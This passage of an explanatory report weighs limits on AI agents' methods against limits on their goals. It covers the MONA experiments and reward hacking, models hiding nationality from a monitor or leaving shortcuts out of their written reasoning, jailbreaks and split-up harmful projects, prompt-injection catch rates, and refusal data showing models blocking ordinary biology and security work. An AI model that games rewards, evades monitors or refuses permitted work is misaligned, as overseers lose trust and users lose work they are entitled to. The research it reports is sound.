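Step rewards are also harder to assign for agents than for mathematics. An equation is right or wrong, but opening a file is useful only if it helps the agent complete the task. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that researchers therefore have to estimate an action's value from what eventually happens. One way is to rerun the rest of the task many times from each action. With 50 actions and 20 reruns for each, scoring one attempt takes 1,000 further runs. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), this approach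 is unreliable and becomes infeasible on long, complex tasks.

Asking a model to judge each step is cheaper, but the agent may learn to exploit the judge. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) uses human labels to test how well models judge the steps of tool-using agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the judge with automatic checks where possible. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) scores intermediate results by whether they meet the task's explicit conditions and are supported by the recorded evidence.

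Some step rewards make training more efficient without anyone having to approve the steps. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's own attention, a measure of which earlier text influenced its output, to estimate which steps mattered to the final response. It then rewards or penalizes those steps depending on how well the task ended. On ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science tasks, this improved results throughout training and reduced the agent's interactions with the environment by 29.9%. The gain doesn't show that limiting an agent's methods preserves its capability, because AttnSR still rewards a strange method that ends well.

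The best kind of step reward may also depend on the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes research in which smaller models benefited from rewards that changed in stages, while larger ones learned faster from simpler, frequent rewards. Similarly, weaker models gained more from the added structure of fixed workflows.

### MONA: rewarding one step at a time

An agent rewarded for each step can still learn methods that its overseers don't understand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step also gets credit for later rewards, so the agent can learn to take a harmless-looking step that makes it easier to cheat on a later score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking and propose a way to remove the incentive for it.

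In situation $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

the immediate reward plus the expected later rewards, which the factor $\gamma$ can discount. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

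Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. The overseer must judge the action without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look promising to the overseer.

The Google DeepMind researchers tested MONA in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. For example, if the program should recognise isosceles triangles, all ten tests could use isosceles triangles. Each test would be correct, but a program that always answers "yes" would pass them all.

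Suppose the model earns 0.1 for writing tests, whether they are thorough or trivial, and its program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to that reward, giving 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA scores the test-writing step at 0.1 in both cases, so it gives the model no reason to prefer trivial tests. In the experiment, ordinary training did produce trivial tests and earned a higher measured reward than MONA, but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

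In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the models learned to signal nationality through their tone. They described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances with suspicion, and the monitor almost never objected. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, these models' performance dropped sharply. The MONA models were unaffected and scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

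The monitor does not seem to have caused the hidden signals. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its effect, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid them. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box, then pushed both boxes into the hole and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed only one box into the hole.

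MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on results. In another version of the loan test, the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model would make from the rewritten application. The hidden signals returned, because they led the copy to better-scoring decisions. Estimating the value of an agent's steps by rerunning the rest of the task would probably create the same problem.

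### What MONA gives up

MONA agents almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary ones. In the tests above, most of the lost reward came from behaviour nobody wanted, such as using an applicant's nationality. But the method would also discourage a good step if the overseer couldn't see why it was good.

Farquhar's team illustrates this with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would have given it low approval, so an agent trained with MONA would have found it very hard to learn.

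The size of this loss depends on the overseer's foresight. The researchers prove that if approval perfectly reflects the value of the best possible continuation, MONA finds an optimal strategy. If approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from the resulting position, the agent does at least as well as the expert. An agent trained with MONA can therefore exceed human performance, but it can't rely on rewards for steps whose value humans don't recognize.

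None of the environments contained a brilliant strategy that the overseer missed, so nobody has measured that loss. The closest evidence comes from the grid environment, where the researchers added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent had to take more future rewards into account to do the task well. Even with large errors, some setting between MONA and ordinary training let the agent do the task without cheating, but the agent cheated again when it looked too far ahead.

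A simple calculation shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose a familiar step leads to a result worth 0.6, and a strange one leads to a measured result of 0.9. If the strange step is genuinely good, MONA loses 0.3 by avoiding it. If the measurement is wrong and the result is worthless, MONA gains 0.6. With $p$ as the probability that the strange step is genuine, MONA does better on average when

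$$0.9p < 0.6, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

For a proof that Lean can check, $p$ is close to 1 and MONA would be a poor choice. MONA makes more sense when the agent can influence its own score and a false success would be harmful. This fits the weak form of the claim about method limits, since good steps are hardest to recognise in advance on open-ended tasks.

MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, the model could still write a program that listed the expected answers to its tests. Shorter steps are easier to check, but the overseer has to judge more of them. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the risks were still limited and monitoring was usually enough. They intended it mainly for much more capable systems.

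### Training pressure on written reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes about its methods without changing the methods. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a training run in which the scoring system could see the model's written reasoning, so training put direct pressure on that reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

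According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used terms related to reward hacking 61% less often in its reasoning over the course of training. But features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

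In a similar run where the scoring system could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. The figures show that a limit on methods in training can change what is visible in the reasoning without changing the method. They don't include the effect on capability, and the comparison doesn't establish that the pressure also caused the rise in shortcuts.

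## What limits on goals cost: refusals and misuse classifiers

Developers also use training to limit which goals an agent may pursue. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A company writes a detailed policy on which requests the model should refuse, then trains the model on examples that people and other models produce from it. After this refusal training, the model declines to write, say, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

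Users can sometimes get around this training with a jailbreak, an unusual prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Companies therefore add misuse classifiers, separate models that read the request and the answer and block answers that would help with harms such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Unlike auto mode's classifier in Claude Code, which checks whether an action fits what the user wants, a misuse classifier checks whether what the user wants is harmful.

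### Where the line runs in cybersecurity

Many security tasks are dual use, meaning that they can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic sorts them into four categories for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block |
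| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The blocks in the third row are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many of the false positives therefore result from this choice, and a more accurate classifier would let the company block fewer harmless requests for the same protection.

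Some blocked requests still get an answer. When a classifier stops Fable 5 from responding, a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus series responds instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. The user then loses the difference in quality between the two models.

### Five queries in 10,000

Limits on goals reduce capability least when they cover only a few rare and very dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested classifiers that mainly guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a set of written rules about allowed and forbidden content. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers caused about 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

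Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both costs by checking in two stages:

1. A probe, which is a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces while it writes, scores every exchange at almost no cost.
2. If the score is high, a separate classifier reads the request and answer together. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores and decides whether to stop the answer.

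Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. It needed 3.5% as much extra computing as the older design, so if the older design added 23.7%, the new one adds less than 1%.

The improvement is smaller than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests. The 0.38% figure counts conversations, each of which may contain many queries. When Cunningham and colleagues ran an older-style system themselves, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. But the 0.05% includes any justified blocks, so the rate of wrongful blocks is lower.

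The more efficient system was also at least as hard to defeat. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. One weakness is too few to estimate a precise rate, but there is no sign here that Anthropic gained the efficiency by weakening protection.

### Refusals of ordinary biology

Safeguards reduce capability much more when they cover more than weapons. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that posed almost the same task for different proteins. In one set, the model had to design a molecule that binds to a harmless human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin that US law controls. The table shows how often six of the models refused the harmless and the most sensitive versions.

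| Model | Harmless | Most sensitive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 points |

Opus 4.7 refused harmless prompts more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, which already refused all of the most sensitive ones. The extra refusals therefore brought no benefit on this test, though they may have made the model harder to jailbreak, which the test didn't measure. Refusing the sensitive prompts wasn't necessarily right, since they also described legitimate research. On 15 further prompts that were plainly harmful, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and both Claude models refused every time, while Mistral Large 3 refused only once in 75 attempts.

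Grok's results show that a model can refuse all the plainly harmful prompts without refusing much ordinary work. At least on these prompts, most of the refusals of ordinary work by other companies' models were avoidable, because they came from how those companies distinguished harmful requests from ordinary ones.

Weidener and colleagues tested single answers, but wrongful refusals can do more damage inside an agent's task because, like errors, they accumulate over steps. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a wrongful refusal that the agent can't get around, the agent will finish only about 59% of five-step projects ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$).

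LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested agents on two sets of tasks written by experts: 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 that looked like research but concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and harness, the agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

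Part of that reversal comes from the test's design. The routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", while the experts had written the hazardous ones to avoid such words. Real attackers would do the same, so the result still exposes a weakness in filters that react to wording. GPT-5.5's provider blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model could consider them, while the model refused 4%. Letting the model reason about a request first might therefore reduce wrongful refusals, but it wouldn't necessarily catch many more hazards. When LatchBio asked agents to judge the tasks instead of doing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous ones, up from 13%.

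### Defenders who use attackers' words

Security work has the same problem with vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2% of the prompts. The rate was 43.8% for requests to make systems more secure and 34.3% for requests to analyse malware, but zero for requests to analyse logs. The models all date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

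Saying that they had permission did not help students avoid refusals, which helps explain why refusals are hard to fix. Prompts that mentioned permission were refused more often (21.8%) than prompts that didn't (11.6%), and when the researchers removed those statements from the same prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%. With Claude Code's action classifier, by contrast, a sentence about the scope of the task sharply reduced wrongful blocks. An action classifier acts on the user's behalf, so it can accept such a sentence as true. A misuse classifier has to allow for dishonest users, because an attacker can also type "I'm on the blue team".

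More recent evidence on security work comes mostly from complaints. SC Media reported that Claude Code users filed more than 30 complaints about wrongful blocks in April 2026, some of them over ordinary programming and security teaching material. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block that month after a question about new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Complaints show what kinds of work the classifiers interrupt but not how often, because people rarely report the requests that go through.

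### Blocking almost all of biology

Fable 5 is the clearest case of a broad goal limit. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic had found that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it couldn't yet reliably tell such work from medical work. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

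The launch data made the limit look cheap. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. But a low overall rate is compatible with a very high rate in one profession. Suppose biologists and security specialists account for 4% of sessions and meet a block in 90% of them, while everyone else meets one in 1% of sessions. The overall rate is

$$0.04 \times 0.90 + 0.96 \times 0.01 = 4.6\%.$$

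The loss to the blocked biologists depends on how much better Fable 5 was than its replacement, Opus. In a blind comparison, Anthropic scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. A biologist who got Opus instead could still work, but with noticeably worse help.

Anthropic argues that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. Biologists were no worse off with the limit than with no release, and everyone else could use the model earlier. But biologists lost most of the benefit they would have gained from an unrestricted release. Both comparisons are fair, but the second matters only if Anthropic would have released Fable 5 without the limit, and its account of the risk suggests that it would not have.

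In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85%. The change mostly helped clinicians and people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. The model still switched for virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said it wasn't yet usable for professional research. Professional researchers, who had lost the most capability, therefore gained relatively little.

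In June, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to find software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said several weaker models could find the same flaws. If so, the new classifier prevented little additional harm, even though it disrupted work unrelated to security.

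### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, provides the best measurement of how much these safeguards reduce an agent's capability. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%.

The safeguards thus lowered Mythos's score by 5.1 points, or about one in 12 of the tasks it had completed. The loss would probably have been larger if a weaker model, Opus 4.8, hadn't taken over the security tasks that the safeguards blocked. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this benchmark, so the true loss could be somewhat smaller or larger. Still, this limit on goals visibly reduced performance in general computer work. Some limits on methods reduce performance less. When Bechard and colleagues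 took the shell away from an agent, its success rate didn't fall.

That loss remained after Anthropic loosened the safeguards. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software flaws but not to write exploits for them. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5.

A limit on goals can also act as a limit on methods. A programmer who has repaired a flaw may want an exploit to test the repair. Anthropic allows the programmer's goal, a secure system, but a classifier that blocks exploits rules out this method of testing it. Goal limits therefore reduce capability partly because they block steps in permitted tasks.

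### Trusted access

Companies have responded to complaints by loosening safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request at different access levels. When a user asks for working exploit code for a published flaw, the default GPT-5.5 refuses or a filter stops the chat. For an approved defender, the model writes the code and a harmless server to test it on. If the defender then asks it to try the exploit on a live website, the model refuses, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group, will do it. OpenAI says it trained that version mainly to refuse less rather than to make it more capable.

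Anyone can claim to have permission, so under trusted access the company verifies the claim once, outside the conversation. The model or classifier then no longer has to infer from the user's wording whether the user has permission.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and Anthropic caps the number of approved users in the upper two:

| Tier | Who may apply | Approved users |
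|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days. It may turn down organisations whose main business isn't cyber defence, whose identity it can't confirm, or whose customers are mostly military, intelligence or police. An independent penetration tester can get only the lowest tier. Companies can't yet apply for permission to sell security scanners built on the model. The classifiers may still block some work that an approved user's tier allows.

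Such schemes replace a recurring loss of time with a one-off loss, which favours large organisations. Suppose wrongful blocks take half an hour a week from each security specialist, and the application and its security requirements take 20 hours. If approval ends the blocks, a team of ten recovers that time in four weeks, while a specialist working alone takes 40.

Biologists have had to wait longer. In August, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models and had only just enrolled the first participants in a scheme for the life sciences. By September it planned to extend the scheme, but Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, objects that such schemes could reserve useful scientific tools for selected institutions and shut out ordinary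 academics in countries such as Brazil. This is one person's complaint, but trusted access does leave the limit fully in place for the people who find it hardest to prove who they are.

### The same average, different losers

A hypothetical company with 1,000 employees is choosing between an approval rule for its agents and a goal limit that blocks all biology. The table shows the minutes each person would lose per week.

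| Group | People | Approval rule | Goal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 100 | 48 | 0 |
| Biologists | 20 | 8 | 600 |
| Everyone else | 880 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 1,000 | 12 | 12 |

The company loses 12,000 minutes a week under either limit. Under the approval rule, every employee loses some time, and programmers lose the most because their agents take the most actions. Under the goal limit, each biologist loses ten hours, while 98% of employees lose no time.

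If the company surveyed 30 randomly chosen employees about the goal limit, there would be a 55% chance that none of them was a biologist ($0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$). The survey would then show no loss from the limit. The approval rule would annoy everyone in the sample, so the company would probably hear far more about it, even though both rules cause the same total loss.

The same amount of lost time can also do different amounts of harm. Eight minutes of clicking a week is a nuisance, but a biologist who loses ten hours may give up on the agent or switch to another company's. If the biologists are developing a drug that the whole company depends on, their 12,000 minutes matter more than the same time spread across the staff. But a concentrated loss is easier to fix, because getting 20 people verified for trusted access is much easier than making approval prompts painless for 1,000.

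### When a goal limit costs more

A narrow limit on goals usually reduces an agent's capability less than a rule that affects every action. The newer Constitutional Classifiers would block about five of 10,000 queries. Auto mode's classifier would wrongly block about 40 of 10,000 harmless actions at its reported error rate, and an approval rule could interrupt the user for all 10,000.

These counts don't measure how much each block hinders the user. An agent can often reach its goal another way when one action is blocked, but when the goal itself is blocked, the user must rephrase the request, accept a weaker model or give up.

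For a broad goal limit, let $s$ be the share of a user's work (by value) that falls in the blocked field, and $f$ the share of that value the replacement model still provides. The user loses

$$L = s(1-f).$$

Suppose the replacement provides 60% of the value. An office worker who does 1% of their work in the blocked field then loses 0.4%, while a biologist who does 90% of their work there loses 36%. An approval rule that makes every user lose 5% is far worse than the goal limit for the office worker but far better for the biologist. The loss is the same under both limits for a user who does 12.5% of their work in the blocked field ($s = 0.05/0.4$).

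Limiting an agent's goals therefore reduces its usefulness less than limiting its methods when the limits cover rare requests, and for most users of a general product. This stops being true once a limit covers a large part of what someone does. A ban on programming would make Claude Code nearly useless to its users, and no approval rule could reduce its usefulness more.

### Projects divided into innocent parts

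A goal limit can also be cheap because it misses things. Suppose someone divides a harmful project into 50 requests, each of which looks as innocent as ordinary traffic. If the classifier flags 0.05% of such requests, the chance that it flags any of the 50 is only

$$1 - 0.9995^{50} \approx 2.5\%.$$

A classifier that rarely refuses ordinary users will also rarely refuse someone who splits a harmful project across several conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found attackers doing something similar within single prompts, scattering the words of a forbidden question through computer code and having the model put them together. Classifiers that read the answer alongside the request made this harder, but they can't connect parts of a project that arrive in separate conversations.

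Some determined users hide what they are working on. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic cut off a group of researchers who had evaded its geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic doesn't know whether they were trying to make a weapon.

To catch attacks spread over many requests, a company has to examine those requests together. Partly for this reason, Anthropic began storing all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days when it launched Fable 5. This was a drawback for business customers with strict privacy rules, whatever they used the model for, and refusal rates don't measure it. By September, Anthropic was letting eligible customers use the model without this storage while it built a system that keeps the data under the customer's control.

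Method limits fill only part of this gap. An approval prompt is useless against a malicious user, who will approve every step. A sandbox without internet access would stop an agent from attacking someone else's network, however the user had divided up the plan, but it wouldn't stop the agent from explaining how to grow a pathogen.

### No test on the same tasks

No published study appears to compare limits on goals with limits on methods on the same tasks. LatchBio's benchmark measures only refusals, and the studies of Sapien, CaMeL and similar systems measure only limits on methods.

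The closest thing to a comparison is a pair of results from versions of Terminal-Bench. Fable's safeguards lowered its score by 5.1 points, while the strictest limits in Davidovich and colleagues' test lowered scores by 7.1 to 18.3 points. These results fit the view that limits on methods reduce capability more than limits on goals do, but the agents, the tasks and the strictness of the limits all differed. The safeguards also affect mainly security tasks, so a benchmark with more of those would show a larger loss, and one with only spreadsheet tasks might show none.

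Anthropic already has most of what a proper test would need. It could run Fable and Mythos, each with and without an approval rule, on the same tasks. These could include ordinary work from several professions, planted prompt injections, and requests from users posing as legitimate researchers. Reporting the results by profession, rather than as a single average, would show whose work each limit hinders.

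## Competitive pressure on coding tools and personal agents

Companies have had to choose limits for their agents without such a test, and their choices provide some indirect evidence. If limits on methods make an agent much less useful, customers are likely to move to products with looser limits, and companies are likely to loosen their own to keep those customers.

### Branwen's argument

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, Gwern Branwen predicts that AI systems that act by themselves will outcompete systems that only advise people. Branwen was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed that advanced AI could remain a "tool". Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and shows it but leaves the driving to the user.

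Part of Branwen's case is that people are slow. If human checking takes up a share $h$ of the time a process needs, and the AI's part becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k},$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. Suppose a task takes ten minutes, five of which go on waiting for a person. An AI that is ten times faster brings the total down to five and a half minutes. Without the person, the task would take 30 seconds. The better the model becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person.

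Branwen adds that people may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players may consult a computer, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later they picked among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses what to try can gather the information it most needs. AlphaGo, for example, reached professional strength by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. And an agent can always decline to act, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool. This repeats the subset argument and its weakness, which is that a fallible agent may act when it shouldn't. Branwen accepts that the agent needs enough experience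 to learn when acting doesn't help.

The essay is about systems that either take no actions or need a person's approval for every action. Its argument about speed therefore applies directly to approval prompts, but much less to a sandbox or a read-only login, which don't make the agent wait for anyone.

### The main replies

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that narrow AI services would win economically even though agency has advantages. Others reply that most of a system's intelligence comes from training a large model to predict existing data. On this view, acting is a specialised use of that intelligence, and a company can add as much agency as a product needs.

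Another reply is that an agent can do more than give advice and still have limits. Trading algorithms buy and sell without waiting for anyone's approval, but trading firms restrict what the algorithms may do. Competition can lead companies to stop having a person approve each decision while keeping other limits in place.

Branwen concedes that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but says the pressure towards them will always exist. This makes the prediction hard to test, because a market full of restricted agents could mean either that the pressure is weak or that law and fear are holding adoption back. The clearest evidence against the prediction would be a restricted agent that kept its customers while an equally capable but less restricted one was available at the same price.

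*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies build agents because users want them. This is plainly true in 2026, but it doesn't establish which limits users will accept on the agents they buy.

### Three coding tools replace the prompt

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026, a month after Anthropic introduced auto mode. Codex works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. It previously needed the user's permission for anything outside the sandbox, even fetching an ordinary web page. With Auto-review, a second model decides whether to allow these actions. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the sandbox and its network and file limits stay the same.

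Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 actions stayed in the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went outside it, and the reviewer approved 713 of them.
- After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

The old mode would have interrupted the user 720 times. Across OpenAI's own use, stops fell by a factor of about 200.

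In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection. The prompt injection rate fell to 90.2% when the tests included attacks that deleted or tampered with data, though the researchers thought most of the additional misses weren't serious. Testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer. Harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer, so the sandbox still has to contain them.

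GitHub's Copilot followed in October with assisted permissions, and Amazon's coding tool Kiro followed in November with "Approve for me". The three products differ mainly in what they do when the reviewing model does not approve an action.

| Product | If the reviewing model does not approve |
|---|---|
| Codex | The agent receives the reason and looks for another way; repeated refusals stop the run |
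| Copilot | The user decides |
| Kiro | Kiro blocks the action if it looks unsafe and asks the user if the model is unsure; after three steps in a row with a block, the user decides |

Amazon published the most useful figures on the old arrangement, in which users approved tool calls themselves. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) covers one week of interactive command-line sessions. Users had to decide on 15.8% of the agent's tool calls, and they allowed 97.1% of these. At those rates, 1,000 tool calls would interrupt users 158 times to catch four or five actions they didn't want. In 13.4% of sessions, the user trusted all tools from the start, so Kiro never asked for approval. Anthropic reported a similar approval rate for Claude Code and a higher share of unchecked sessions.

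When Amazon's own staff used the new feature, permission rules settled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the rest. It passed about 2% of those to the user, or six in every 1,000 actions. The figures of 158 and six are only roughly comparable, because Amazon's staff may use Kiro differently from its customers, and the staff's own rules may have produced further prompts. Kiro leaves the feature off by default and charges customers for the reviews.

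### Did the limits become looser?

That depends on how well users had been checking. Suppose dangerous actions are spread evenly over Kiro's sessions, and users catch 13.6% of those they see, like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment. With 13.4% of sessions unchecked, the old arrangement would stop

$$0.866 \times 0.136 \approx 12\%$$

of dangerous actions. If users were as careful as the participants in Yan's experiment, who blocked 59.6% of overreaching actions, it would stop about 52%. A reviewing model that caught 90%, as OpenAI's did on its own tests, would be stricter than either. Giri and Raina don't report how many dangerous actions Kiro's reviewer catches, so Amazon's customers can't make this comparison.

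Under competitive pressure, the companies stopped requiring a person's decision for most actions, as Branwen predicted. That requirement had made people wait. But OpenAI kept its sandbox, and Amazon offers one alongside the new feature.

### Rivalry, complaints or better safeguards

The evidence for shared complaints is strong. Giri and Raina quote Kiro users who were tired of approving every request. Codex users avoided approval prompts by switching to full access or by writing very broad rules, such as allowing every command that begins with "python". One had permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its safeguards off. These users could turn off the checks in the product they already had, so they didn't need to switch to a rival. Even a company without competitors would have had a reason to replace its prompts.

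Better safeguards also played a part. Trębacz and colleagues found that more capable models were better at recognising risks and working out what the user intended. A few years earlier, a model-based reviewer would have been a worse substitute for a person. Kiro's reviewer currently runs on an Anthropic model, so Amazon could offer the feature without first training its own reviewer.

The main evidence that rivalry prompted these features is that four companies introduced similar ones within eight months. Giri and Raina also quote an Amazon employee who said that Kiro's version "closes a major feature gap", which suggests a comparison with other tools. But the same timing would also be likely if the companies had heard the same complaints and gained access to capable reviewing models in the same year.

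The explanations also reinforce each other, since a complaint matters more to a company when the customer can easily leave. Still, they predict different things:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Rivalry | Customers leave for tools with fewer prompts, and companies loosen limits soon after a rival does, without new safety results |
| Complaints | Companies loosen limits wherever prompts are frequent, even in tools whose users can't switch |
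| Better safeguards | Companies loosen limits after a reviewing model passes safety tests, and tighten them again if it starts to fail |

Usage by OpenAI's own staff gives some support to the second row. Most of the text that Codex's desktop app processes for them now comes from Auto-review sessions, even though they have much less freedom than customers to choose a rival's tool. A company could learn more by randomly giving some customers fewer prompts and comparing how many in each group leave for another product.

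Some products have kept human approval. Work, an agent from the French AI company Mistral, asks before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*. OpenAI's approach varies by product. Its *Workspace agents security overview* describes agents for businesses that need human approval by default for actions that change something, although the person who builds an agent can alter this. Rivalry alone can't easily explain why one company would let a model review code but ask a person about business records. The reason may be that a mistaken code change is often easier to undo than an email to a customer.

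### OpenClaw's freedom and its accidents

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and by the end of January 2026 it had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of interest. Its users gave it access to their messages, files and accounts. They could decide how much access to allow, and no company set a minimum level of caution.

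*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) credits such agents with large productivity benefits but calls them "insecure by default". The same agent loop reads material from strangers, takes actions, installs extensions and has broad permissions on the computer. A prompt injection in an email could therefore cause the agent to run commands on its owner's computer.

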